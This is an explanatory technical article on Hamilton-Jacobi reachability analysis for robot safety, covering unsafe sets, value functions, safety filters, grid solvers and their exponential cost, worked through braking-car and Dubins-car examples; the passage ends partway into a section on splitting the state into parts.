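# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for robot safety, from collision avoidance to learned latent spaces

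## Failure states, unsafe states and safety filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines. For a given machine and kind of failure, it computes the situations in which the machine can no longer avoid failing, and the actions that keep the machine out of those situations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), lists automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and route planning for many vehicles at once among the method's applications. More recently, roboticists have begun to use it for robot arms that work from camera images, where the failure may be spilling a bag of sweets, even without a collision.

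The method exists because an action that looks safe can lead to failure later. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a car approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating causes no collision at that instant, but a few moments later no amount of braking will keep the car from hitting the queue. A rule that forbids only collisions would allow the acceleration. The hard part is working out in advance, for every situation, whether failure can still be avoided.

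### A car and a wall

A simpler version of the traffic jam is a car driving straight at a wall. Its *state*, the list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, has two entries: the distance d from the bumper to the wall, in metres, and the speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), whose review *The Safety Filter* is the source of much of the vocabulary here, require that a state contain enough information to predict what the system will do. The list must therefore include speed, because a car creeping towards the wall from 3 m away has a different future from one racing towards it from the same distance.

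The *control*, or action, is what the robot can set at each moment, within its hardware limits. This car has weak brakes that decelerate it by at most 2 m/s². The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Here d shrinks by v metres every second, and the pedals change v.

The *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened. For the car, these are the states with d below zero, where the bumper would be inside the wall. A *margin function*, written ℓ, assigns each state a number that is negative exactly in the failure set. For the car, ℓ is the distance d.

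Suppose the car is doing 4 m/s and the driver brakes as hard as possible. With a for the maximum braking, the speed after t seconds is v − at, so the car stops after v/a seconds, here two. In that time it covers

v · (v/a) − ½ · a · (v/a)² = v²/(2a)

which comes to 16/4 = 4 m. Any gentler braking would leave the car faster at every later moment and carry it further, so full braking is the best it can do. The lowest margin the car will ever meet, if it acts as safely as possible, is therefore the distance it has minus the distance it needs:

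V = d − v²/(2a)

This is the *value function* of the problem, for a car moving towards the wall. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the same emergency-braking example and derives the same expression with the opposite sign. At 3 m and 4 m/s, V is −1. The car has not crashed yet, but it will, because even under full braking it reaches the wall after one second, still moving at 2 m/s. At 5 m and the same speed, V is +1, and the car can stop 1 m from the wall. At 4 m, it stops just touching the wall, which counts here as safe.

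| Distance d | Speed v | Stopping distance | V | Can the car still avoid the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4 m/s | 4 m | −1 m | no |
| 5 m | 4 m/s | 4 m | +1 m | yes |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | +2 m | yes |
| 5 m | 6 m/s | 9 m | −4 m | no |

The states with negative V make up the *unsafe set*: all states from which the car can no longer avoid failure, including those in which it has already failed. All other states form the *safe set*. The table shows that distance alone does not determine safety, since a car at 5 m can be unsafe while one at 3 m is safe. The unsafe set also depends on how hard the car can brake. With brakes of 4 m/s², the car at 3 m and 4 m/s can stop in 2 m, so the unsafe set is smaller even though the failure set is unchanged.

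Several fields draw this distinction under their own names. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the "actual" unsafe set from the "effective" one, which they formally call the backward reachable tube. "Tube" means that the system may enter the failure set at any time within the period studied, whereas a backward reachable "set", in their usage, concerns only the end of the period. In robot motion planning, Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable Collision States* defines a state as one of inevitable collision if a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. The section "The region of inevitable collision" in Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* gives a one-dimensional example much like the car, in which the region grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the car's speed to 8 m/s likewise moves the edge of the unsafe set from 4 m to 16 m.

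From every state in the safe set, some action keeps the next state in the set. Control theorists call this property invariance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats it as central to safety because it reduces a requirement about all future time to a condition on the next step. Small invariant sets are easy to find. For example, a robot that stands still in an empty spot will never collide with a fixed obstacle, but Hsu and colleagues note that it may not satisfy some customers. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The aim is therefore to find the largest safe set, since the robot could have worked in any state that an analysis wrongly rules out.

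### Inputs the robot does not control

Most robots also face a *disturbance*, an input they do not control, such as wind, a worn motor or another vehicle. The analysis assumes that engineers can bound the disturbance and that it always takes the worst value within that bound. Suppose wet leaves can reduce the car's braking by up to 0.5 m/s². The car's guaranteed braking is then only 1.5 m/s², and its stopping distance from 4 m/s grows to about 5.3 m. The state at 5 m, which was safe without the disturbance, is now in the unsafe set.

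Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, acknowledge that this worst-case treatment can be too pessimistic for a quantity that is unknown but constant, because it allows the quantity to change at any moment. An alternative is to give the disturbance a probability distribution and accept a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues think that is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a self-driving car, where rare events may matter most. Either way, the guarantee depends on the assumptions about the disturbance. If the leaves reduce the car's braking by 1 m/s², a value function computed for a reduction of 0.5 m/s² will label some states safe even though failure is already unavoidable.

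### Why the computation starts from failure

The most obvious safety check measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, which evaluates ℓ, but whether a state is safe depends on V. Predicting a short way ahead is less crude but can still miss a crash. If the car is 3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s, a simulation of half a second of full braking moves it 1.75 m and leaves it 1.25 m from the wall. The prediction contains no collision, even though the car hits the wall half a second after the prediction ends.

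*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect in simulation, using a car that can brake at 10 m/s² and a controller that minimizes braking. At each 0.1-second step, the controller had to find a plan that avoided the obstacle for the next n steps. With small n, it accepted some starting states from which a collision was already certain, and braked too late from others where prompt braking would have prevented one. At n = 10, a horizon of one second, both errors had nearly disappeared. But one second of braking removes only 10 m/s, so a faster car would need a longer horizon, and in general the required length isn't known in advance.

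Working backwards from the failure set avoids the choice of horizon. The computation first finds the states from which the car enters the failure set on the next step even under full braking. At 4 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, these are the states closer than 0.4 m. The computation then treats these states as failures too and repeats. After one step of braking the car is moving at 3.8 m/s, so the second step adds 0.38 m and moves the boundary to 0.78 m. The third moves it to 1.14 m. The additions shrink as the car slows, and after twenty steps the boundary stops at 4.2 m. This is slightly more than the exact 4 m because the calculation holds the speed constant within each step. The same procedure covers every other speed, and the computation ends when the set stops growing.

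The backward computation classifies all states at once as safe or unsafe, whereas a simulation, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, can check only one trajectory at a time. Forward checks can also be sound. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that simulate the proposed action followed by a fixed emergency manoeuvre, and accept the action only if the simulated robot ends up in a state known to be safe. This gives the right answer for the car and the wall when the manoeuvre is full braking. If the car can also steer, a check that considers only braking will reject some actions after which swerving would have saved the car. The backward computation considers all available actions, which is also why it is computationally demanding.

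### The safety filter

Knowing V, one can protect a robot without redesigning its *task policy*, the controller that pursues the goal. The task policy may be a learned program or a person with a joystick. The *safety policy* is a second controller that always picks the action with the highest value, which for the car means full braking. A *safety filter* connects the two by checking each action of the task policy while the robot runs and replacing or correcting it when needed.

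Suppose the car starts 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with a task policy that tries to hold that speed. V is initially 1. Each tenth of a second at constant speed moves the car 0.4 m closer to the wall and lowers V by 0.4. The filter allows the first two steps, which bring V to 0.6 and then 0.2. A third would bring it to −0.2, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 20 cm from the wall.

The filter requires a definition of failure and a model of how the car moves, but not the car's destination, so the same filter can guard any task policy. Hsu and colleagues show that a filter still allows the best task performance compatible with safety if it uses the largest safe set and overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of that set. They add that for most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute such a filter exactly.

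### From pursuit games to air traffic

The worst-case reasoning comes from military research. In 1948, Rufus Isaacs joined the mathematics department of the RAND Corporation, which then worked largely for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's online biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, his colleagues were discussing how a missile should chase an aircraft, and every scheme they proposed failed against some evasive move. Isaacs concluded that they could not answer the question without also asking how the aircraft could best evade the missile. The resulting theory of *differential games* studies two opponents who continuously steer a moving system towards opposing goals. In one early example, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot.

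Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, finds rudimentary backward analysis in Isaacs's first RAND paper on differential games, written in 1951 and rejected by a mathematical journal. Isaacs formally defined a differential game in a research memorandum, *Differential Games II* (1954), and published the theory as a book in 1965.

An idea from Isaacs explains why a value function can represent a set. He replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the pursuer catches the evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets when both sides play as well as they can. The evader is caught if that distance is below the capture radius, and the best moves in the game of distance are also best in the game of capture. Similarly, the sign of V shows whether the car can stay safe, and its magnitude shows the margin.

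Mitchell and colleagues made the unsafe set practical to compute for general vehicles in 2005. They proved that it is the set of states where the solution of a particular Hamilton-Jacobi equation is zero or negative. They solved the equation numerically with level-set methods, which represent a boundary as the points where a function defined everywhere equals zero. An older approach, which computed the time needed to reach the failure set, gave no information about states outside the unsafe set, where a safety filter can still prevent failure.

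Their application was air traffic, where two aircraft count as having failed once they are within five nautical miles of each other. The unsafe set stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards. On about 1,600 cases with data from the Oakland control centre, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Conditions were favourable because, at high altitude, three numbers for relative position and heading describe a pair of aircraft well enough.

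### Failures without a formula

A robot arm in a kitchen can fail in ways that are harder to specify than a collision. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) give three examples: coffee overflows because the robot pours too fast, dishes fall when it pulls a mug from the cupboard, and an open bag of Skittles empties onto the table. Engineers usually write ℓ as a distance to the failure set, which works for collisions. For the bag, that formula would need the position of every sweet and the shape of the plastic, and the dynamics would have to predict how the sweets slide and the plastic folds.

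Anyone can see in a photograph that sweets are on a table, and software can make such judgements too. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) includes written instructions for a model that judges a single moment from two camera views, one of the scene and one from the robot's wrist. The model must report a failure if an object the robot should avoid has moved, tipped over, spilled or broken. An object already lying on its side counts as a failure even after the arm has withdrawn.

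This kind of judgement defines the failure set. The unsafe set also includes earlier states, in which the picture still looks fine. Nakamura and colleagues note that once the robot has yanked the bottom of the bag up too quickly, neither slowing down nor turning the bag will stop the spill. Finding those states requires predicting what each action does to the scene, which is hard to do from raw images because even a small colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train a *world model*, which encodes the robot's observations into a much shorter vector, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action changes that vector. To build their latent safety filter, they look for the unsafe set among these vectors.

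## Computing the safe set on a grid

The classical computation applies when engineers know the robot's dynamics and can write its failure set as a formula. If the state has only a few dimensions, a computer can store the value function V on a grid over the state space. Learned methods replace the grid but keep the recursion used to compute V.

### Control against disturbance

The margin function ℓ is usually the *signed distance* to the edge of the failure set, positive outside the set and negative inside. For a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m centred on the origin, ℓ is the robot's distance from the origin minus 0.5 m. With several obstacles, ℓ is the smallest of their signed distances. Another function with the same signs would give the same unsafe set, but its values would no longer be in metres.

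Fixing the control and the disturbance over the whole period determines the robot's trajectory and the lowest margin along it. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025), which combines a motion planner with reachability, defines the value function as the outcome of a game in which the control maximizes this lowest margin and the disturbance minimizes it.

The outcome of such a game depends on who may react to whom. The standard rule allows the disturbance any *non-anticipative strategy*, meaning that it may depend on the robot's current and past actions but not on its future ones. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with the alternatives. If the robot had to commit to all its future actions in advance, it could not react to what happened along the way. If both sides saw only the current state, the game would match real controllers more closely but would be harder to turn into an equation. Non-anticipative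 strategies let the disturbance respond to the robot's current action as well as the current state. As CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, explains on its website, this small advantage makes the unsafe set slightly larger, so the error is on the cautious side.

For many robots, letting the disturbance depend on the current control makes no difference. Wet leaves that weaken a car's braking do the same harm whether or not their effect can depend on how hard the driver is braking. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, calls dynamics separable when the effects of control and disturbance add up like this. The dependence does matter for a fault that can reverse the steering. If the fault can depend on the current steering command, it can always send the robot the wrong way, whereas a robot with information about the reversal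 could steer to compensate. Wind and leaves do not respond to the driver's actions, but Bansal and colleagues justify allowing the dependence by pointing out that, among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for whatever the robot does.

### From a recursion to a differential equation

Suppose first that time moves in steps and that there is no disturbance. The lowest margin from now on is either the present margin or the lowest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is smaller. The robot's action cannot change the present margin, so it should maximize the second number. This gives

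V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions u of V(next state) }

which is the equation that Nakamura and colleagues later carry over to latent states. With a disturbance w, the second entry becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over w.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the computation starts with V = ℓ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, V is the lowest margin the robot will reach within k steps. For the braking car at 4 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, the successive functions are d − 0.4, d − 0.78 and d − 1.14. They cross zero at the boundaries from the earlier backward computation.

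Starting from ℓ is important because the recursion has more than one solution. If no margin is below −100 m, the constant function V = −100 m also satisfies it but would label every state unsafe. Repeated updates from ℓ approach the largest solution, which is the correct one. Learned methods usually add a discount factor, which leaves only one solution.

To get the continuous equation, let a step last δ seconds and let f(s, u, w) be the rate at which the state changes. The gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each entry of the state. For small δ, the value at the next state is about V + δ·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f). Putting this into the recursion and subtracting V from both sides gives

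0 = min{ ℓ − V, δ·(∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V·f) }

Dividing the second entry by δ does not change whether the minimum is zero. The result is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

min{ ℓ(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + H(s, ∇V) } = 0, with V(s, T) = ℓ(s)

Here T is the end of the period, and H, the *Hamiltonian*, is the maximum over u of the minimum over w of ∇V·f. H is the fastest rate at which the robot's motion can raise V under the worst disturbance. Where V equals ℓ, the robot's margin is at its lowest now, and where V is below ℓ, the margin will be lowest later and V stays constant along the trajectory that results when u and w are both chosen optimally.

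The braking formula V = d − v²/(2a) should satisfy this equation. The distance d changes at the rate −v and the speed v at the rate u, which cannot go below −a, the hardest braking. The slopes of V are 1 in d and −v/a in v, so

H = max over u of ( −v − (v/a)·u )

Full braking, u = −a, gives the maximum, which is −v + v = 0. V does not depend on time, so the second entry of the inequality is zero. The first entry is ℓ − V = v²/(2a), which is never negative, so the minimum is zero as required. If the car is backing away from the wall, v is negative and V is simply d. The first entry is then zero and the second is −v, which is positive, so the minimum is again zero. With the wet leaves, the same calculation works if a is the deceleration the brakes can still produce.

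This check is not quite enough, since the constant −100 would pass it too. The condition at time T rules the constant out. Suppose τ seconds remain and the car cannot stop in that time. Its lowest margin then comes at the end:

V = d − vτ + ½aτ²

At τ = 0 this equals d, which satisfies the end condition. As time passes, τ shrinks, so ∂V/∂t is v − aτ. The slope in v is −τ, which makes H equal to −v + aτ, so ∂V/∂t and H cancel. Once τ reaches v/a, the formula becomes d − v²/(2a) and V stops changing. For the car at 3 m and 4 m/s, V is 3 with no time left, 1.25 with half a second, 0 with one second, and −1 with two seconds or more. A period that is too short can therefore make an unsafe state look safe in the backward computation, as it can in a forward simulation. But the backward solver can check whether V is still changing anywhere on the grid and, if it is, continue.

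### Failing at the end or at any time

Because the equation takes a minimum with ℓ, its solution accounts for failures at any time in the period. Without the minimum, the equation would be ∂V/∂t + H = 0, and its solution would give only the best margin at time T.

Using only the distance at the final time can miss a collision. Suppose the car that starts 3 m from the wall, moving towards it at 4 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and can keep accelerating backwards at that rate after it stops. After t seconds its distance from the wall is 3 − 4t + t². In this model the car enters the wall after one second, comes back out after three, and is 3 m away again after four. Using only the distance at four seconds gives the starting state a value of +3.

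Mitchell and colleagues close the loophole with a device they use in their proof. They allow the disturbance to slow the robot's motion or freeze it altogether. A robot that enters the failure set can then be held there until time T. Freezing helps the disturbance only when H is positive, that is, when the robot would otherwise raise V, and it reduces that rate to zero. The equation becomes

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0

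If the failure set and the dynamics do not change with time, this has the same solution as the variational inequality, and many solvers use it.

Some problems also require the robot to arrive somewhere. In a *reach-avoid* problem, a second function r is positive inside a target set, and the robot succeeds if it enters the target without having failed beforehand. The recursion becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ r(s), max over u of V(next state) } }

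and a positive V means that the robot can arrive safely. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, developed a version for general nonlinear dynamics with two competing inputs. Earlier methods had handled only linear systems or had run into numerical trouble with discontinuities. A safety filter usually needs only the "avoid" part.

### What the solver does

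Mitchell's report describes a solver in detail, and much of its method is still in use. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a program for graphics processors that follows this method and is fast enough to recompute small problems while the robot runs.

For the braking car, we can use a grid with points 1 m apart in distance and 1 m/s apart in speed, up to 6 m/s. The solver begins at time T by setting V to ℓ at every point. At the point for 3 m and 4 m/s, V is 3.

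It then estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points. The slope is 1 in the distance direction and 0 in the speed direction, because ℓ does not depend on speed. With these slopes H is −4, so a step of 0.1 s back in time lowers V by 0.4, to 2.6. The same step lowers V by 0.5 at 5 m/s and by 0.3 at 3 m/s, so V now has a slope of −0.1 in the speed direction. This slope represents the benefit of braking. On the second step H is −4 + 2 × 0.1 = −3.8, and V falls to 2.22, the same value the recursion gave (3 − 0.78).

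The calculation is less simple where V has a *kink*, a place where its slope jumps. Kinks are common even when ℓ and the dynamics are smooth. They arise, for example, where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. The slope p⁻ measured towards the left-hand neighbour then differs from the slope p⁺ measured towards the right-hand one. A common remedy, the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, evaluates H at their average and adds a correction:

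H( (p⁻ + p⁺)/2 ) + ½·α·(p⁺ − p⁻)

The number α must be at least the fastest speed at which the state can move in that direction. The correction, written here for a solver that steps backwards in time, raises V slightly in a sharp valley and lowers it on a sharp ridge. The computed values begin to oscillate if the correction is too small, and the corners of the unsafe set become round if it is too large. A state with more than one entry needs one such correction for each entry.

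More accurate solvers estimate each slope from three neighbours on either side and give the most weight to the smoothest estimates. Mitchell found little benefit from these solvers in a two-dimensional test, but in three dimensions simpler slope estimates were noticeably worse on sets with sharp features.

V has no gradient at a kink, so it cannot satisfy the equation there in the usual sense. Mathematicians therefore look for a *viscosity solution*, a continuous function that may have kinks. At a kink, the definition places conditions on the gradients of smooth functions that touch V from above or below. The name comes from equations with a small smoothing term that acts like the viscosity of a fluid. Mitchell compares the Lax-Friedrichs correction to such a term.

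The time step is also limited, because each update uses only nearby grid points and the state must not travel past them in one step. On the example grid, the fastest car moves 0.6 m in 0.1 s, which is less than the 1 m between points. Weekly and Bayen limit this movement to three quarters of a cell. Halving the grid spacing therefore means halving the time step.

After each step, the solver keeps the smaller of the old and new values. When a car is backing away from the wall, H is positive, so the update alone would raise V above d. Taking the minimum keeps V at d, the car's current margin. Weekly and Bayen warn that without this operation, values at safe states can grow, so the solver computes a different object.

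A grid covers a limited range of states, but the robot can leave that range. Headings cause no problem, since 360° is the same as 0°. For other state variables, the solver has to assign values to points just outside the grid. Mitchell chooses values that move away from zero, so that no false failure set appears there. How a solver treats the edge can affect the result. On a four-dimensional pursuit problem, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set was at first 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the one from hj_reachability, a widely used program. The unsafe set touched the edge of the grid, and the two programs differed in how they treated the edge and how they chose α. When both choices matched, the sizes agreed to within 0.6%.

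The solver repeats its steps until V stops changing or the chosen period ends. The gradient of V then determines the safety policy, which takes the action at each state that gives the largest ∇V·f against the worst disturbance. Choosing an action for one instant is much easier than searching over whole sequences of actions.

Some level-set programs periodically reset V to a signed distance to keep its slopes well behaved. This leaves the boundary of the unsafe set almost unchanged, but Mitchell notes that it corrupts the values and slopes elsewhere. Such programs therefore require care when a safety filter relies on those values.

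### Turning away from a round obstacle

The standard test case after braking is the *Dubins car*, named after the mathematician Lester Dubins. It drives forwards at constant speed, and its only control is how sharply it turns. Its state has three entries, two for position and one for the heading θ.

Nakamura and colleagues use such a car to compare their latent filter with a grid solution, which they treat as the ground truth. It moves at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians (about 72°) per second, and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m. There is no disturbance. The Hamiltonian is

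H = cos θ · ∂V/∂x + sin θ · ∂V/∂y + 1.25 · |∂V/∂θ|

where x and y are the position. The last term shows that the best action is to turn as hard as possible in whichever direction raises V.

The boundary of the unsafe set follows from geometry. At full lock the car drives in a circle with radius R equal to its speed divided by its turn rate, 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. Suppose it is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle from a distance D. If it turns left, the centre of its turning circle is 0.8 m directly to its left. The car and the two centres form a right-angled triangle, so the centres are √(D² + R²) apart.

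The car just misses the obstacle if the two circles touch from outside. The distance between their centres is then the sum of their radii, R + r, with r = 0.5 m for the obstacle:

D² + R² = (R + r)²

D = √(r² + 2Rr) = √(0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 1.02 m

The car must therefore begin its turn about 1.02 m from the centre, or 0.52 m from the obstacle's edge. A gentler turn would carry it further forward before it moved far enough sideways. Turning right gives the same distance by symmetry.

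The same triangle gives V for a car heading at the centre. If the car turns as hard as it can, its lowest margin is √(D² + R²) − R − r.

| Distance to centre | Present margin ℓ | V |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.50 m | 0.85 m |
| 1.50 m | 1.00 m | 0.40 m |
| 1.02 m | 0.52 m | 0.00 m |
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m | −0.02 m |
| 0.80 m | 0.30 m | −0.17 m |

A car 1 m from the centre is still half a metre from the obstacle, but it will clip the edge whatever it does.

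A car that is not aimed at the centre can turn later. If its line of travel passes 0.25 m to one side, it can turn towards that side as late as 0.77 m before it draws level with the centre. If the line passes 0.5 m to one side, it need not turn at all. For a single heading, the unsafe positions therefore form a drop shape, made up of the round obstacle and a pointed region on the side from which the car approaches. The tip of the drop is a kink, where turning left and turning right are equally good. As the heading changes, the drop rotates around the obstacle. A filter that made every car turn 1.02 m from the centre would also interfere with cars that were about to pass the obstacle or had already passed it.

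Nakamura and colleagues use the squared distance from the centre minus 0.25 as their margin instead of the signed distance. The two have the same sign everywhere, so they give the same unsafe set. But 1 m from the centre, their margin is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the size of V has a different meaning. Their car can also change its action only every 0.05 s, during which it travels 5 cm, so it must start turning at the last opportunity before the 1.02 m mark.

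### Errors that shrink but have no fixed sign

The computed V should get closer to the true V as the grid gets finer. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) summarize the supporting theorems in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. Crandall and Lions proved that *monotone* schemes, in which raising a value at one time step never lowers a value at the next, converge to the viscosity solution. Their error bound shrinks with the square root of the time step, so halving the bound requires a time step one quarter as long. The bound does not cover the more accurate slope estimates that many solvers use, because those estimates are not monotone.

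Measured errors are considerably smaller than the bound suggests. Mitchell tested his solver on a problem with a known answer, an unsafe set shaped like an ice-cream cone, with a disc at one end and a sharp tip at the other. Going from 50 to 800 grid points per side reduced the average error about 140-fold. The largest error, which was at the tip on the coarsest grid, fell about twelvefold, roughly in proportion to the grid spacing, and stayed below a third of a cell on every grid. On a three-dimensional pursuit problem, Mitchell and colleagues compared their result with about 240,000 points on the exact boundary. The largest error was about one cell and the average under 3% of a cell.

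Even a small error can cause an unsafe state to be labeled safe. Mitchell and colleagues state that their method aims for accuracy and that its error may have either sign. The step-by-step calculation for the braking car erred on the cautious side, giving 4.2 m instead of 4 m. Using the speed at the end of each step instead of the start would give 3.8 m, and a car at 3.9 m would be labeled safe even though it cannot stop in time. Both versions approach 4 m as the steps shrink, so convergence alone does not show whether the error on a particular grid is cautious or unsafe.

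Tabbara and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a lower and an upper bound on V. They follow all the states in a grid cell at once, whereas an ordinary solver follows single points. They simulate the centre of the cell for one step, then draw a region around the result large enough to contain every state the rest of the cell could have reached. The whole cell is safe if the lower bound is positive and unsafe if the upper bound is negative. The program splits the remaining cells into smaller ones and repeats the calculation.

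These bounds hold on a grid of any fineness, which is a stronger guarantee than convergence. The method requires a known limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart, and the upper bound also requires a finite list of actions. The guarantee applies to a model that moves in time steps, so it does not cover collisions between steps. The tests covered five systems with up to five state variables.

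### Corrections to the theorems in 2026

The grid calculation relies on a *level-set theorem*, which states that the sign of V separates the unsafe set from the safe set. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) that the 2005 theorem of Mitchell and colleagues lacked a condition. For every state and action, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that any velocity between two possible ones must also be possible.

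Their counterexample amounts to a robot that moves forwards at 1 m/s towards a single forbidden point. The robot can choose any sideways velocity from −1 to 1 m/s, while the disturbance adds either −1 or +1 m/s. By switching quickly between the two, the disturbance can make the robot pass arbitrarily close to the point, so V is zero and the 2005 theorem classifies the state as unsafe. Yet the robot can always miss the point. If it does not steer, the disturbance must push it at least slightly off the line, because the disturbance is never zero. The robot then steers at full speed in the direction of the push, and the disturbance can at most cancel that motion. The wet leaves satisfy the missing condition, since they can reduce the braking by any amount from 0 to 0.5 m/s².

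A second problem is that the theorem requires obstacles to include their edges and targets to exclude theirs, so states with V = 0 always count as losses for the robot. Hirsch and colleagues give an example in which a theorem for reaching a target implies success at V = 0, although the disturbance can prevent it. The braking example uses the opposite convention and counts a car that stops just touching the wall as safe. That is correct for this car, but with a disturbance, V = 0 may not determine whether a state is safe.

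All these disputes concern states exactly on the boundary. A grid solver misplaces the boundary by some fraction of a cell, so the corrections hardly affect computed sets. According to the paper, practitioners need not worry about them immediately. They matter more for proofs, which often rely on the uncorrected theorem.

Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) bring separate versions of the theory together in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They start from five standard tasks that earlier work had treated under different assumptions. The robot may have to avoid failure, reach a target by a deadline, be in a given set at the deadline, or do either of the last two while avoiding failure.

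In the new formulation, the robot succeeds if it reaches the target by the deadline or is in the final set at the deadline, provided it avoids failure until then. One equation covers this task, and each of the five standard tasks follows from a suitable choice of target, final set and failure set. If there is no target and the final set adds no restriction, the equation becomes the variational inequality for avoiding failure. Targets and obstacles can also move, and the functions describing them need only be continuous.

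The paper shows that solving the two parts separately and taking the higher value at each state can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot on a line starts at −2 and has four seconds. It can move right at up to 1 m/s, while a disturbance pushes it at up to 1 m/s in either direction. The target is the stretch between −1 and 1, and the final set is everything to the left of 1. The robot can fail either part taken alone, because a steady push to the left keeps it out of the target and a steady push to the right carries it beyond the final set. But it must cross the target to get beyond the final set, so it always succeeds at the combined task. The two separate values are therefore negative while the true value is positive, and only solving the combined equation gives the right sign.

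## Why the computation grows exponentially with state dimension

The grid must hold a value for every combination of state entries, because each entry's effect on safety depends on the others. The braking car, for example, is safe 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s but unsafe at 6 m/s. A grid of 51 distances and 51 speeds has 51 × 51 = 2,601 cells, and each further state entry with 51 values multiplies that number by 51.

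| State dimension | Cells at 51 points per dimension | Memory at 4 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,601 | 10 kB |
| 3 | 132,651 | 0.5 MB |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 MB |
| 5 | 345 million | 1.4 GB |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 GB |
| 10 | 119 million billion | 480 million GB |

The last row fits a common model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The model's ten state variables are three position coordinates, three velocity components, the pitch and roll angles, and the rates at which those two angles change.

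A coarser grid gives only limited help. With the same 6.8 million cells as the four-dimensional grid, a six-dimensional grid would have only 13 points per dimension, and a ten-dimensional grid only 4. Four points spread across a 20 m room are almost 7 m apart.

Finer grids also need more time steps, because the longest permissible step shrinks with the grid spacing. In n dimensions, halving the spacing requires 2ⁿ times as many cells and twice as many steps, so the work grows by a factor of 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 16 in three dimensions and 32 in four. Measured times roughly follow this rule. In four dimensions, going from 31 to 51 points per dimension should multiply the work by (51/31)⁵, or about 12, and Weekly and Bayen's GPU program took 13.5 times as long.

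### Grid solvers in 2026

Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, cite an earlier four-dimensional computation that took three days.

Small problems can now be solved much faster. In November 2026, Weekly and Bayen reported solving a three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per dimension in 8.9 ms on a single workstation graphics card. A four-dimensional pursuit problem took 16 ms with 31 points per dimension and 220 ms with 51. A controller that updates 30 times a second has 33 ms for each update, which is enough time to solve the four-dimensional problem on the coarser grid but not on the finer one.

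They write that "the exponential scaling in state dimension is unchanged by this work." With the same speed per cell and number of time steps, a 51-point grid would take about 11 seconds in five dimensions, ten minutes in six and more than 120 years in ten. The six-dimensional grid would also need several times the card's 20 GB of memory.

The speed matters most for robots whose circumstances change. Engineers have usually computed the unsafe set once, before the robot starts, and stored it as a lookup table. If wet leaves reduce braking more than the engineers assumed, the table is wrong. A robot that can solve the problem again in a few milliseconds can use a new estimate of the friction, the wind or its load, although it still needs a way to obtain that estimate. On a small computer made for robots, the solver took 29 ms for the three-dimensional problem and 54 ms for the coarse four-dimensional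 one.

Weekly and Bayen solved a reachability problem repeatedly in a simulation of six firefighting drones in shifting wind. The program computed ten times a second which drone could reach each part of a 20 by 20 km area first. Each solution took 4 ms, but the problem had only two dimensions and concerned reaching fires rather than avoiding failure. They did not test a safety filter that recomputes its unsafe set as the disturbance changes, which they leave for future work.

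### Splitting the state into parts

Some large problems are really several small ones. Suppose a robot slides across a floor towards the corner of a room. Its state has four entries: its distance d₁ from the east wall and its speed v₁ towards it, and the same two numbers, d₂ and v₂, for the north wall. If the robot can brake at up to 2 m/s² in each direction independently, each direction is the braking car again:

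V₁ = d₁ − v₁²/4 and V₂ = d₂ − v₂²/4

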